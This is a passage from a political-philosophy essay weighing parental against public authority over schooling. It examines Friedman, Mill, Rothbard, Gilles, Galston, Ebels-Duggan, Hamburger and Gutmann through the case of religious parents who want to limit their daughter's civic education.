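The footnote fits badly with the rest of the essay. Friedman defends leaving a person alone as long as his action "affects mostly himself". But a white couple who choose an all-white school are deciding for their child, and the school's policy affects the black children it turns away. If a democracy needs common values badly enough to tax everyone for schools, a willingness to treat fellow citizens as equals is surely a candidate.

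### Where vouchers stop short of sovereignty

Friedman's vouchers would give parents a wide choice among schools, but he leaves the community to decide, through "its accepted political channels", which kinds of education have the greatest social benefit and how much to spend on them. He expects little argument about the early years, for which "the three R's cover most of the ground". He thinks people agree less about what older pupils should learn, and that well before college there is too little agreement to justify imposing a majority's views on everybody.

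The hypothetical parents from the small religious community could therefore use a voucher at a government-approved school of their own faith. That school could leave out lessons on how laws are made unless voters had made them part of the required minimum. Friedman gives voters a reason to require them, since he defends public funding as a way of preparing citizens. But he also relies on near-unanimity about the basics, and the parents could reply that families like theirs do not agree.

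Friedman later came to favor fewer conditions on vouchers. In an interview about a year before his death, quoted in Show-Me Institute's *Milton Friedman’s Vision for School Choice*, he wanted vouchers for everyone, with "few or no restrictions on how they can be used". At 92, he told Education Week (2005) that he would be amazed if government did not almost completely stop running schools. His 1955 scheme would have enforced minimum standards largely by having government approve schools. If parents could spend vouchers without restriction, the public would pay for education with little control over its content, which is much closer to parental sovereignty.

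### Mill's examinations

The introduction to *Choice & Freedom*, Education Next's interview with Friedman, notes that Mill had proposed something similar a century earlier. In *On Liberty*, Mill treats it as almost self-evident that the state should compel the education of every citizen "up to a certain standard", and complains that hardly anyone dares to say so. Friedman's main reason for a required minimum is the benefit to other people, but Mill gives equal weight to the child. He calls having a child without a fair prospect of feeding its body and training its mind "a moral crime" against both the child and society.

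Yet Mill did not want the state to do most of the teaching. He called a general state education a "contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another", in whatever shape pleases those in power, whether a monarch, a priesthood or a majority. He thought state schools should exist, if at all, as one experiment among many, unless a country was too backward to provide schools any other way. If the government required a good education instead of providing it, parents could find one where they liked, and the state could help poor families with the fees. Mill thought this would also end the quarrels between sects and parties over what the state should teach.

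To enforce the requirement, Mill proposed public examinations in which every child, at a fixed age, would have to show that he or she could read. If a child could not, and the father had no good excuse, the father might have to pay a moderate fine, working it off if necessary, and the child might be sent to school at his expense. The examination would be repeated every year with a wider range of subjects. Compared with Friedman's inspections of schools, Mill's examinations of children leave parents freer to choose how they teach, including at home, but are harder on parents whose teaching fails.

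Whoever writes an examination has a good deal of influence over the lessons that prepare for it. Mill saw the danger in this and wanted examiners to stick to facts. On religion and politics, they could ask what people believe and on what grounds, but not which belief is true. An atheist might have to know the arguments for Christianity but would not have to profess belief in them. Children would still grow up as members of the established church or as dissenters, but they would be "instructed churchmen, or instructed dissenters". The safeguard is useful but incomplete, because choosing which facts every child must know is a political decision.

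Under Mill's rules, an examiner could ask the invented parents' daughter what the neighbours believe, but not whether the neighbours are mistaken. Mill does not say clearly whether such questions belong to the compulsory minimum or only to the voluntary examinations beyond it. Either way, he is an awkward source for Ruderman and Godwin, who cite him against Gutmann. His fear of state schooling supports their case, but he would also fine a father whose child could not read.

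### Rothbard's rejection of compulsion

In *Education: Free and Compulsory*, the American economist Murray Rothbard (1926–1995) objects to compulsory attendance as well as to public schools. He also opposes minimum standards and official certification of private schools.

Rothbard argues that children vary so much in ability and interest that any common standard does an injustice to most of them. Even a rule that every school must teach arithmetic, he says, would cause needless suffering to children whose talents lie elsewhere. His ideal is one teacher for each pupil, and he considers parents the natural teachers because they know and love the child. If they cannot teach, they can hire a tutor. He regards schools as an inferior substitute whose only advantage is that they cost less.

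This is a better argument against rigid standards than against all standards. Children who find arithmetic difficult will still need it as adults, if only to count their wages. A government could set a short list of subjects and let children learn them at any pace, and Mill's scheme already allowed for excuses.

Rothbard's deeper objection is to the state, which he defines by its legal monopoly on violence. He quotes the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, who argued that a government that tries to make good citizens must first decide what a good citizen is and then mould children to that pattern. Rothbard thinks every such government will end up teaching obedience to itself. He traces compulsory schooling in modern Europe to Martin Luther, who he says wanted to use it to impose Lutheran doctrine. He also asks how Americans would react if their government published newspapers with taxpayers'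 money, forced everyone to read them and banned others that fell below its standards.

The newspaper comparison works well for adults, who can choose what to read, but a six-year-old can't, so someone else will choose for her. But Rothbard has a good point against Friedman when he says that certification makes private schools "in effect, extensions of the public school system". Friedman compared school inspection to restaurant inspection, but an inspector who checks for common content chooses part of what the school teaches, whereas a health inspector doesn't choose the menu.

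Rothbard next asks whether the parent or the state should oversee the child, and insists that there is no middle ground, though Friedman and Mill both take middle positions. He puts the child in the parents' charge because they produced the child, and people in a free society own themselves and their products. Locke had already denied that parents make their children in the sense that would give them ownership. The argument also undermines itself, because everyone is somebody's child, and if producing a person conferred ownership, nobody would begin life owning himself. Rothbard seems to sense the problem, since he puts "ownership" in quotation marks and lets the state protect children from violence as "future freemen".

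Rothbard says that the state has no grounds to interfere even when parents teach their child nothing. He again relies on Spencer, who held that a person violates someone's rights only by actively taking away a freedom that the other already had. On this view, a parent who fails to teach a child takes nothing away, however badly he behaves. Rothbard also quotes the writer Isabel Paterson, who accepted that some children would remain illiterate and thought that in a free country such people "might as well be left so".

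If omissions never violate rights, it is hard to see why a parent should have to feed a child either. A text in the Mises Institute's *Mises Daily* accepts much of this consequence. It argues that a child's helplessness cannot justify a legal duty to keep the child alive, because one person's needs cannot place enforceable obligations on another. Most defenders of parental authority would not go nearly that far. They usually make an exception for abuse and neglect, while Rothbard makes one only for abuse.

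Spencer's distinction also fits a father who never gets round to teaching his son better than it fits the invented parents, if their daughter asks to attend the free school down the road and they forbid it. They would be stopping her from doing something she could otherwise do, which is what Spencer meant by an infringement of liberty. To excuse them, Rothbard would have to show that parents may restrict a child's freedom in ways that nobody may restrict an adult's, and for that he would need the same missing step as Fried.

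### What each writer lets the state do

| | Fund | Require | Inspect | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman, in 1955 | General education for every child, through vouchers | A minimum education with some common content | Schools that accept vouchers | Some schools, partly because small places may have room for only one |
| Mill | Fees for families who cannot pay | A minimum of general knowledge, starting with reading | Children, by yearly examination | At most a few schools in competition with others |
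| Rothbard | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Fried's extension argument, taken alone, applies only to what the state may require and inspect. It leaves open who should pay for schools or own them.

Rothbard would let the invented parents teach their daughter whatever they liked, but they would have to teach her themselves or pay someone else. Friedman would give them public money to cover the cost of a school, but the public could refuse to approve the school. If the parents were poor, they might well have more schools to choose from under Friedman's proposal, even though they would not have final authority.

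## The pluralist argument against public control of values

Fried and Rothbard both needed to derive power over a child from a parent's own freedom, and neither did so convincingly. The pluralist defence of parental control avoids this problem by starting from disagreement among citizens. Sensible, decent people disagree about how to live, and a school that teaches values has to take sides. Parents should therefore choose the side for their own children, rather than have the government choose it for everyone. Someone can accept this without believing in natural law or thinking that parents own what they produce.

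### Where Gilles draws the line

Stephen Gilles, an American law professor, makes this case at length in *On Educating Children: A Parentalist Manifesto* (1996). In a passage quoted by Western Standard, a Canadian news site, he writes that parents "have better incentives to act in their children's perceived best interests" than the state does. His other premise is that reasonable people disagree about what a good life is and how to prepare a child for it.

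In his 1999 review essay *Hey, Christians, Leave Your Kids Alone!*, Gilles restates his conclusion that the state should defer to parents unless their view of their child's best interests is "plainly unreasonable". In court, the government would have to show that the parents' choice harms the child overall, with evidence "so strong as to preclude reasonable disagreement". It could meet this standard against parents who starve or brutalise a child, or who keep a child from learning to read, write and calculate. Where reasonable people still disagree, officials may try to persuade parents but may not compel them.

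Gilles would let the state step in when parents abuse a child, and also when kind parents raise an illiterate child. The Western Standard column describes abuse as the only exception Gilles makes, which is too narrow.

Gilles sets the bar high partly in answer to James Dwyer, a law professor who wants courts to decide such disputes by the child's best interests, with no presumption in the parents' favour. Gilles objects that this standard treats every choice short of the best one as a harm, whereas people would not ordinarily say that a father harmed his son by picking the second-best school in town. He also doubts that judges can identify the best choice, because they see a child briefly, do not live with the results, and in his view tend to believe the state agencies that regularly appear before them.

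Dwyer says that he relies only on widely accepted secular values. Gilles replies that Dwyer's proposals, such as bans on corporal punishment and on teaching teenagers that sex before marriage is always wrong, depend on disputed ones. Gilles is right that people dispute these things. But he relies rather heavily on how common a practice is to show that it is reasonable, and many common practices have turned out to be indefensible.

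Under Gilles's rule, parents do not quite have the final say, because a court decides whether their view is plainly unreasonable. In practice, though, his exceptions are close to the narrow definition of neglect on which parental sovereignty depends. The hypothetical parents would probably win, because their daughter can read and do arithmetic, and officials would struggle to prove beyond reasonable disagreement that not studying legislatures harms a girl in her community.

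### Galston on diverse ways of life

Gilles's argument depends on parents being good guardians. The political theorist William Galston puts more weight on the ways of life that parents pass on. At a panel on his book *Liberal Pluralism*, transcribed in Pew Research Center's *Value Pluralism and the Challenges of Freedom* (2002), he said that he began as an admirer of Aristotle but came to doubt Aristotle's claims that one way of life is best and that the political community should direct all other communities.

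Galston replaced the first claim with value pluralism, which he took from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. On this view, good and bad are objective, but there are many human goods, they differ in kind, and no common scale ranks them. A life of prayer and a life of scientific research may both be good without either being better. He replaced Aristotle's second claim with political pluralism. *The Practice of Liberal Pluralism* describes this as the view that individuals, parents, associations, religious bodies and the state are all sources of authority, "no one of which is dominant in all spheres". He also added expressive liberty, the ability of people and groups to live by their deepest beliefs about what gives life meaning.

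Galston concludes that even a perfectly democratic decision can exceed a government's authority. His examples include outlawing religious schools and making children salute the flag against their conscience. He also denies that a democracy's principles must govern every group within it. He argues that the Catholic Church may keep women out of the priesthood, although an ordinary employer may not discriminate this way. According to The American Prospect's review of *Liberal Pluralism*, he wants the law to apply a strong presumption in favour of parents who clash with public authorities over schooling.

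Not all liberals would accept this. Burtonwood (2003), in *Isaiah Berlin, Diversity Liberalism, and Education*, recounts Galston's distinction between liberals who prize individual autonomy and critical reasoning and those who prioritise toleration of diverse communities, including illiberal ones. *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration* draws a similar distinction and connects it to schooling. Liberals who value autonomy most tend to be sceptical of extensive parental rights over education, while those who value toleration most tend to support such rights because they think a life of deference and tradition can be good even if the person living it never assesses it.

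Galston's theory is weaker than his examples. Leslie Green observes in a review of *Liberal Pluralism* that the book adopts and explains value pluralism without defending it. Even if value pluralism is true, *Four Strikes for Pluralist Liberalism* raises the problem of how a pluralist can privilege expressive liberty. If human goods cannot be ranked, it is hard to see why a family's expressive liberty should usually outrank a shared civic education, which is also a good. Galston can answer that the state needs an especially strong reason to coerce people. That principle is respectable, but it comes from liberalism, not value pluralism.

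The political theorist Stephen Macedo, who spoke on the same panel, argues in *Diversity Within the Bounds of Justice* that liberals who care about keeping a constitution stable will also attend to forming competent citizens. In his review of Macedo's *Diversity and Distrust*, Galston calls the book clarifying but doubts that it will produce the civic agreement Macedo wants.

Galston's political pluralism also limits parents' authority. If no source of authority dominates in all spheres, parents do not automatically dominate in schooling, where the state has a claim too. His presumption can settle close cases in parents' favour, but a good enough reason can defeat it.

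### Ebels-Duggan on why schools cannot be neutral

In *Moral Education in the Liberal State*, the philosopher Kyla Ebels-Duggan argues that a natural compromise, in which public schools teach about many ways of life and endorse none, cannot work. She writes for political liberals, who hold that a government should use its power over citizens only in ways it can justify to them, despite their different religions and philosophies. Following the philosopher John Rawls, she calls the resulting relationship "civic friendship". She considers citizens reasonable if they value that relationship and know that fellow citizens who also value it hold different beliefs.

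Ebels-Duggan thinks the justification for a law should be compatible with the truth of every reasonable citizen's beliefs, so that each citizen can accept it without giving up any of those beliefs. If a policy makes sense only on the assumption that Catholicism is false, no Catholic can accept the reason for it, even if the government never mentions religion. Political liberals usually ask citizens to set aside their deepest beliefs when they argue about laws, which Ebels-Duggan thinks is the wrong test.

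She then considers four ways a school could treat parents' beliefs. It could teach those beliefs and hide the alternatives, teach many views while presenting the parents' view as true or best, present many views neutrally, or promote a single view chosen by the state. Only neutral teaching looks like something a government could offer everyone.

Her main example is *Mozert v. Hawkins*, a 1980s Tennessee case. A school board adopted readers that were also meant to acquaint children with different ways of life and make them better citizens. Some Christian parents wanted their children to stay in public school but be excused from the readers. Gutmann thought these parents objected to any exposure to other beliefs. Ebels-Duggan points out that they said they would accept such exposure if the teacher added that the other views were mistaken. On her reading, the parents thought the readers taught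 that religions are matters of personal preference, which is itself a view about religion that they rejected.

The same problem arises outside religion. Most people are happy for a school to present careers as a matter of taste, but a pacifist thinks joining the army is wrong. A teacher who lists soldiering alongside nursing and carpentry therefore contradicts the pacifist, while calling soldiering wrong would contradict most other parents. The teacher could say she is describing the options without judging them, but Ebels-Duggan doubts that young children can distinguish treating views evenly from thinking them equally good.

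She concludes that no single approach can be justified to all reasonable citizens, and that a liberal state should give parents wide latitude over the worldview in which their children learn. She leaves open whether the state should do this through exemptions, regulated home schooling, vouchers or charter schools.

This is a good argument against claims of perfect neutrality, but it is weaker for older pupils, as she partly concedes. A sixteen-year-old can understand that a teacher is explaining Islam without recommending it. Much of what schools teach also has little to do with anyone's conception of the good life. A lesson on how a bill becomes law can be slanted, but the procedure itself doesn't conflict with any ordinary worldview.

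Ebels-Duggan also gives parents less than Gilles does. She accepts Gutmann's argument that children need to know about other views to respect the people who hold them, and she treats it as decisive against schools that hide those views. The invented parents want such a school, so she would count their demand as unreasonable. They could insist that a teacher present their faith as true, but not that their daughter hear nothing about other faiths.

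One worry is that parents with this much latitude will teach contempt for outsiders. Ebels-Duggan replies that reasonable parents value civic friendship and will want to pass it on. Since she defines reasonable parents as people who value it, this reply is hard to dispute but not very informative, and an official deciding whether to approve a school would still have to find out which parents are reasonable. Her better reply is that teachers who are open about their beliefs can show pupils how to be fair to people who disagree. Teachers who must seem neutral can't show this, because their pupils don't know which views they reject.

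She answers the charge that such schooling violates a child's autonomy by saying that the schooling can certainly produce thoughtful people. She doubts that anybody wants autonomy for children if it means being ready to revise every commitment, since few of us hope that a child will keep an open mind about racism. This leaves open which commitments a school may treat as settled, and reasonable people disagree about that too.

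### Whether teaching is protected speech

Some American lawyers base the case for parents on free speech. Gilles argued in the *Manifesto* that education consists of communicating ideas to children, so a state that interferes with parents' choice of education often interferes with their speech. A curriculum consists entirely of content, and courts make governments meet a heavy burden before they restrict speech because of its content.

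The legal scholar Philip Hamburger takes this further in his Texas Law Review article *Education Is Speech*. He observes that states require parents to educate their children and offer free state schooling. Parents who dislike what the state teaches must therefore pay for an alternative or, if they cannot, accept it. He regards this as direct pressure on their speech. He also argues that a government may not require people to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit. In his view, free schooling does this because parents receive it only if they let the government's teaching replace their own.

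Hamburger objects to the pressure to use state schools. In this article he does not object to laws that require education, and he leaves aside the regulation of private schools. States could remove the pressure with tax relief or vouchers, and public schools could continue. He accepts that governments have a compelling interest in an educated population, but not that they have one in educating it themselves. He also warns that officials who teach "civic ideals" may end up teaching the state's ideals.

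Rothbard's comparison of public schools with government newspapers has some force, since one body selects what most children hear for six hours a day. But freedom of speech ordinarily protects a speaker from being silenced, and a mother who dislikes a lesson can still tell her son at supper that it was wrong. Hamburger answers that school takes up so much of the day that it crowds out her teaching. This is a fair objection to a full timetable, but not to an hour a week of lessons on government.

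Parents also need authority over a child, not just a right to speak, to keep the child from hearing somebody else. Hamburger himself relies on parents' authority over minors to explain why they have speech rights in a child's education that other adults lack. The speech argument therefore assumes the authority in dispute and cannot show how far it extends.

The objection to financial pressure on parents also depends on what kind of right they have over schooling. Altman (2025), in *Rights Against Influence and Subversion*, distinguishes rights that protect people only from coercion from rights that also protect them from influence. An American government may not urge people to join a religion, but it may encourage them to marry or have more children. If parents' control of schooling is more like marriage than worship, a free public school is only encouragement, which the government may offer.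 Hamburger would reply that schooling is speech, which is protected from influence as worship is, but calling schooling speech does not settle whether it should be classified that way.

### Whether affection makes parents better judges

Gilles's claim about incentives is strongest on questions about a particular child. A mother is more likely than a judge to know whether her son is bored, frightened of the other boys or ready for algebra, and she will care more if a decision about him turns out badly. Gilles claims only that parents are generally better guardians of their own children than officials are of other people's, not that they never err.

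Parental love is less help in deciding what a future citizen needs to know. A mother does not learn how juries work by loving her son. Her love also gives her a reason to care about his prospects, but much less reason to care about the strangers his vote will help govern. If he grows up knowing nothing about government, most of the harm falls on others, as Friedman's account of neighborhood effects would predict. Devoted parents could each sensibly spend the time for civics on something more useful to their own child, and together raise an electorate that none of them would have chosen. Relatedly, Bowman writes that if parents share the public's interest in creating citizens who perpetuate democracy, this is coincidental.

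Gilles replies that legislators have no special insight into children either, and that interest groups would influence any code they wrote. He could add that politicians have a stake in what voters believe about them. The public's better claim to decide what citizens need therefore rests on the fact that everyone else, including other children's parents, has to live with the result, not on officials being wiser or kinder than parents.

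Some recent legal writers accept a large role for parents but explain it in a way that gives the public more say. Zinigrad (2025) argues that parents' powers over education are a kind of regulatory authority, not rights, and that parents exercise them because society has an interest in each child's good education. Dailey describes parents as standing in the place of the state, with constitutional duties to ensure their children acquire the knowledge and skills citizenship requires. On either account, parents may still choose the school and the bedtime reading, but they could not defend leaving out civics by saying that it concerned no one else.

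### Whether disagreement counts against parents too

Citizens disagree about the good life, so the state should not settle the question for every child. But a parent who settles it for one child also does so despite that disagreement. The child may grow up to reject the parents' answer, and the parents may disagree with each other. If a Catholic mother and an atheist father separate, respect for reasonable disagreement does not determine which of them should choose the school.

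To argue from disagreement about values to parental control, Gilles needs the premise that parents are the better guardians. Without it, disagreement counts against giving anyone unchecked control over what a child comes to believe. The premise is doubtful on civic questions, as argued above.

Ebels-Duggan argues that no one can raise a child without taking a stand on disputed values, so somebody has to choose, and the only plausible candidates are the state and the people raising the child. If the state chooses, it coerces citizens who reject its reasons, whereas parents who choose for their own child leave other families free to choose differently.

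This difference between the two is real, but only for adults. For the girl, her parents' decision is just as compulsory as the government's would be, and the law backs it. Ebels-Duggan acknowledges that a policy must also be justifiable to children, and that this is hard because a small child has no worldview to appeal to. Gutmann's charge that diversity among families can be superficial also starts from the child's position, since a child may hear of only one faith in a country that has many.

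Even if somebody has to choose, one party does not have to choose everything. Parents could decide which faith a school teaches as true, while the public requires the school to describe some other faiths accurately. The kind of schooling Ebels-Duggan prefers works roughly like this. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to deny the state a monopoly on these choices, and a fairly good reason to deny parents one.

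### Scattered and uniform errors

Defenders of parents can grant that families make as many mistakes as governments do, but argue that families' mistakes are scattered while a government's mistake reaches every child. This is a better reply than claiming that parents know best. Gilles comes close to it when he notes that general legislation must produce errors in many individual cases. Mill's wish to see many experiments in schooling suggests a similar argument.

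If families and governments are equally likely to choose a bad education, letting families choose independently does not reduce the expected number of badly educated children, but it greatly reduces the risk that every child is badly educated. Suppose there are a million children, one per family, and a family or a government has a one-in-ten chance of choosing badly. The expected number of badly educated children is 100,000 in both cases. If families choose independently, the actual number will almost certainly be within about a thousand of that. If the government chooses once for everybody, the number will be either zero or a million.

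Dividing control of schooling among families removes the chance that one mistake harms every child at once, though it does not reduce the average number of children harmed. If every adult had learned the same falsehood, few people would be able to notice it. When families choose differently, parents can compare results and copy their neighbours, and the country keeps some adults who were taught something else. This is a strong reason to keep schooling varied on disputed moral questions, where no examination will reveal the mistake.

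Families do not choose independently, however. They belong to churches, read the same advice and buy the same textbooks, so an error can spread through a whole community without any government ordering it. Public authority can also be scattered, as it is where local boards run the schools. Even if all public schools teach the same error, parents can read the syllabus and voters can demand a new one. But if a single family leaves out something important, perhaps no one outside the home will know.

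The Prindle Institute takes the opposite view of the risk in an article about moving control of American education from the federal government to the states. It argues that decentralising makes it more likely that some authority will get a child's education wrong, and leaves the outcome to the "sheer dumb luck" of birthplace. The article concerns states, but luck plays an even larger part when each family decides, and a child whose parents choose badly does not benefit from the good choices of other families.

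The reply is stronger the more the government wants to impose. It is very strong against a compulsory curriculum that teaches every child what makes life worth living, but much weaker against a short list of required subjects. A mistake in that list would waste some of each child's time but leave parents free to teach the rest. If the invented parents' daughter never needed to know how laws are made, the lessons would have wasted a few of her afternoons.

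## Gutmann's case for shared authority instead

The pluralists argued mainly against a state that decides by itself how children should live, and Gutmann agrees with them on this. *Democratic Education* rejects both Plato's family state and the state of families because each gives one party all the authority over schooling. In *Parental Duty and the Shape of the Future*, a critique of her book, Charles Howell (2005), who defends home schooling, quotes her view that the authority of either family or state "has to be partial to be justified".

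### The argument in steps

Gutmann makes her case against the state of families on pages 28 to 33 of the book. In outline, it runs like this:

1. A child belongs to a family and is also a future citizen.
2. If parents alone hold authority over her schooling, they may use it to predispose her to the family's way of life.
3. Some parents will use it to keep her from learning about other ways of life, or to teach her disrespect for the people who follow them.
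4. Neither the child nor her fellow citizens have to accept that.
5. So parents may not have exclusive authority over schooling.

Most people accept that a child belongs to both a family and a state. Gutmann argues that belonging to a democratic state gives the public a say over her lessons, because the citizens of a democracy share in ruling it. As Sherry explains, children therefore have a claim on the state to an education that will enable them to take part. A believer in parental sovereignty may object that a child can also belong to a church or a football club, which get no such say. But a football club can at worst expel her, whereas the state can tax her and try her in its courts, and will give her a vote on how other people live. Citizenship is also largely involuntary, even for many immigrants, as Gutmann (2010) points out in *Educating for Individual Freedom and Democratic Citizenship*.

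Gutmann thinks that parents and citizens have a legitimate interest in passing on some of the values they care about most, whether or not those values are correct. Her 1993 article quotes the legal theorist Bruce Ackerman, who says that adults have no right to see themselves as "master gardeners" who can tell weeds from flowers among future citizens. Gutmann would let families and communities encourage some values and discourage others. She argues in the book that children need to know who they are before they can choose sensibly what to become, and that without this knowledge their choices will be "endless and meaningless". For her, an upbringing in one faith is therefore a good start, as long as someone besides the parents also has the authority to add to it.

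Gutmann's example of parents who would misuse exclusive authority is racist parents. Howell complains that defenders of public schooling dwell on bigots and cultists, and replies that the failings of a few parents don't show that most are incompetent. He is right, but parental sovereignty would give every parent the final say, including those few. A sovereigntist could propose taking authority only from parents who teach contempt, much as the law now does with parents who beat their children, but officials would then have to find out what each family says about its neighbours at home. Most parents would surely rather have their child sit through a lesson on other religions than accept that scrutiny.

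The moral case rests mainly on the claim that nobody has to accept such an upbringing. Gutmann defends the child's claim against Fried, who treated shaping a child's values as part of a parent's own freedom. According to Howell, she holds that a principle of adult liberty requires the state to limit what parents may do, because the child will also become an adult and must be able to reason about different ways of life to choose well among them. This is close to the argument that a child has a right to an open future. Other citizens can object too, because the people the child learns to despise will have to live under laws that the child later helps to make.

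Parents also stand to lose. Howell reports Gutmann's worry that intolerant parents who raise intolerant children help create a society that will interfere with families in the next generation. A religious minority keeps its freedom only as long as other people's children grow up willing to leave it alone. The hypothetical parents from the small religious community have particular reason to care, since their neighbours greatly outnumber them.

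Howell observes that Gutmann denies only that the arguments of Locke, Aquinas and Fried justify absolute parental authority. He is less impressed by her remark that children are no more the property of their parents than of the state, because none of these writers called children property. The remark does fail as a rebuttal, but it also denies that children belong to the state, which Howell could have welcomed.

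Gutmann's conclusion denies parents exclusive authority, but a careful defender of parental sovereignty claims only the final say. Her reasoning extends fairly easily to this weaker claim. Suppose the state could offer any lesson, but every parent could veto it for their own child. The parents most likely to veto a lesson on other religions are those who want their child to know nothing about them, so the children Gutmann worries about would be the ones who missed it.

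### An ornament for onlookers

Gutmann calls the pluralism of the state of families superficial. Its defenders may say that leaving families alone at least protects many ways of life, but in a passage quoted in *Supplement For Third Class*, she writes that this variety serves as "little more than an ornament for onlookers".

Gutmann values diversity because it enriches people's lives by expanding their understanding of how others live. A valley of ten villages, each with its own faith and school, would look diverse to an outsider. But if no child ever visited another village, that diversity would not give the children this understanding. Each would know only one way of life, just as if all ten villages shared it.

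She adds that children must acquire certain values as they learn about other lives, above all mutual respect, because diversity is neither possible nor desirable without such values. If the villages despised each other, the valley might not stay peaceful for long. It is hard for a girl to respect people she knows only through adults who think them wicked. A school can introduce her to their beliefs through a teacher who has no need to refute them. So Gutmann argues that a state that leaves everything to parents gives up its "most effective and justifiable instrument for securing mutual respect".

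Gutmann does not use "mutual respect" to mean treating every belief as equally good. She criticises "values clarification", a method then widespread in American schools, which taught pupils to reason about moral choices without favouring any answer. In her view it encouraged children to conclude that everyone has an opinion and nobody can say whose is right. She thinks a teacher should criticise racism, not just help pupils clarify their views about it. Similarly, in the 2010 essay she wants the history curriculum to include the contributions of different groups, but denies that schools must treat all cultural practices as equally valuable. Here she is closer than one might expect to the Tennessee parents in *Mozert*, who objected to readers that seemed to make religion a matter of preference. The invented parents' daughter would learn that her neighbours are her equals as citizens, but she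 could still think their creed mistaken.

The "ornament" charge is somewhat unfair to the adults in the valley. A man who lives by his own faith among people who share it gets a great deal from his village, and he isn't an onlooker. Galston's pluralism starts from goods like this. Exposure also has a drawback that is easy to overlook in Gutmann's argument. If the ten villages sent their children to one school, there might well be fewer than ten ways of life in the valley after three generations. Gutmann can accept that loss more easily than Galston can, because she values diversity for what people learn from it. Whether mixed schooling produces respect is a separate empirical question.

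### How Gutmann divides the authority

Gutmann divides authority over education among parents, citizens and teachers, and gives none of them exclusive control. Parents keep authority over moral education at home and can pass on their own idea of a good life. Citizens decide through democratic politics what schools should teach in common. Teachers help children to understand and evaluate ways of life that their families do not favour.

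Gutmann further divides the citizens' share among levels of government. As Sherry describes it, Congress would set minimum standards and require the subjects essential to any just democracy and those that distinguish the American one. State and local governments would carry out these requirements and add to them. Gutmann thinks purely federal control would turn the schools over to a bureaucracy and end effective democratic control, while purely local control would make the country "a collection of democratic city-states". She relies on teachers to stop a majority from simply perpetuating its own beliefs through the curriculum.

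Nonrepression and nondiscrimination bind parents, school boards and teachers. Nonrepression requires the state to cultivate children's reasoning as well as avoid stifling it, and nondiscrimination protects children even when their parents care little about their schooling.

Within these limits, a majority has the right to decide even when it is wrong. If a school board spends too many hours on local history, parents have to put up with the mistake until they can outvote the board. But a board that forbids any discussion of a minority's religion has exceeded its authority, even if every voter in the district approved. Gutmann defends the limits on democratic grounds. A majority that stifled the next generation's reasoning, or left some children out, would take away those children's chance to govern in turn.

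The scheme asks a lot of teachers, and Gutmann lists reasons why American teachers were in no position to protect nonrepression when she wrote. They had low pay and status, little control over their classrooms, unions with interests other than good education, and tenure and seniority rules that gave them few incentives. Sherry finds the list obvious and the proposals for putting the scheme into practice thin. She much prefers a footnote in which Gutmann collects some of the subjects that state legislatures had required schools to teach. California required lessons on kindness to domestic pets, Wisconsin on the vitamin content and health value of dairy products, and Maine on virtue and morality for at least half an hour a week. None of these laws was repressive, but they give little reason to trust legislatures to write a curriculum.

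Under Gutmann's scheme, the hypothetical parents would keep their authority at home. She allows private schools as well as public ones, so they could send their daughter to a school of their own faith, as long as it taught about other religions and how laws are made.

### Vouchers

Gutmann discusses vouchers on pages 64 to 70 and distinguishes two ways of defending them. Advocates who appeal to each parent's right to control a child's schooling rely, she says, on "the fundamental premise of the state of families". Others defend "more sophisticated" plans that let parents spend vouchers only at schools that meet minimal standards, and she acknowledges that these plans make substantial concessions to the democratic purposes of schooling. Plans of this kind, including Friedman's 1955 proposal, no longer create a state of families by her own definition, since parents share authority with whoever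 writes the standards.

She still opposes vouchers. Her objection in the book is that they "leave too little room for democratic deliberation", not that they give parents too much choice. Parents who dislike what a public school teaches have to argue about it with other parents and with the board, but with a voucher they can leave without having the argument. Mill hoped to end such quarrels, but Gutmann thinks they are worth having because people who debate a curriculum come to understand the subject and each other better.

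This objection is weaker against a regulated plan than an unregulated one, because voters would still have to debate what the minimal standards should contain, and that may be the part most worth debating. Gutmann also gives three reasons why vouchers appeal to Americans who don't want to live in a state of families, and all three count in favour of vouchers. Public schools are so centralised and bureaucratic that parents and other citizens have very little control over them, poor parents are the only ones who cannot leave, and many schools are bleak by any common-sense standard. If there was already so little deliberation about public schools, vouchers could not destroy much of it. She could reply that the remedy is to give citizens back their control over the schools, though a parent whose son is in a bleak school now may not want to wait for that.

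In 1993 Gutmann made a broader case against what she calls truly privatised schooling. Unconstrained vouchers, she argued, risk more segregation by race, religion and ethnicity, and reduce the opportunities of disadvantaged children whose parents are unlikely to find them a good school. Her main objection is that such plans implicitly deny the government's responsibility for nonrepression and nondiscrimination. She compares schools with the police. A town may hire a private company to patrol its streets, but it remains responsible for public safety. She expects officials who privatise schools to be tempted to give up responsibility for them too.

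The comparison is a good one, but it also implies that if a town may hire and supervise a private police force, a state may pay and inspect private schools. Her point about tempted officials is then a reason to inspect those schools properly.

### Whether a minimum standard would be enough

Someone could accept all of Gutmann's argument and still think it proves rather little. Suppose the law required all schools to teach reading, how laws are made, what the main religions believe and why citizens owe each other respect, and left everything else to parents. No parent could then use a school to keep a child ignorant of other ways of life, and fellow citizens would have some protection against contempt. Parents would not have exclusive authority, but they would be sovereign over everything above that minimum. Nondiscrimination even sounds like a minimum, since it requires an education adequate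 for democratic politics, not the best one available.

Gutmann would first ask who decides what the minimum contains. In the 2010 essay, she says that citizens often reasonably disagree about what makes an education adequate to equal citizenship, and concludes that they should deliberate about it and try out local variations. If each parent could settle the disagreement for their own child, there would be no common minimum. The public must therefore have the final say over the required minimum, but this argument doesn't show that it needs a say over anything else.

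Gutmann's better answer is nonrepression, which is hard to write down as a list of subjects. Her 1993 article describes a lesson that the education historian Diane Ravitch watched in a public high school in Brooklyn. The teacher asked whether the United States had been right to drop the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. He kept asking his pupils how they knew what they claimed rather than lecturing, and by the end most of them had tried out different points of view. Gutmann values such a class because it makes pupils more willing and able to argue about politics while respecting reasonable differences. A school could cover every subject on the required list, including the beliefs of the main religions, and still punish pupils for asking questions.

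So the minimum would have to cover how schools teach as well as what they teach. That makes it harder to inspect and more intrusive than the objector probably hoped, but it is still only a limit on parents. It gives the public no share in decisions about the rest of the timetable.

Gutmann believes the public does have such a share. She writes that citizens value schooling for more than its moral and political purposes, and want children to appreciate literature, science, history and sports. Conscious social reproduction includes handing these on. But her case against the state of families does not establish that a majority may choose the novels. That depends on her separate claim that citizens have a legitimate interest in passing on the values that matter most to them. This claim is plausible inside a public school, where somebody has to choose the novels for everyone, but much less plausible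 for a family that is content to use another school and meet the required minimum there.

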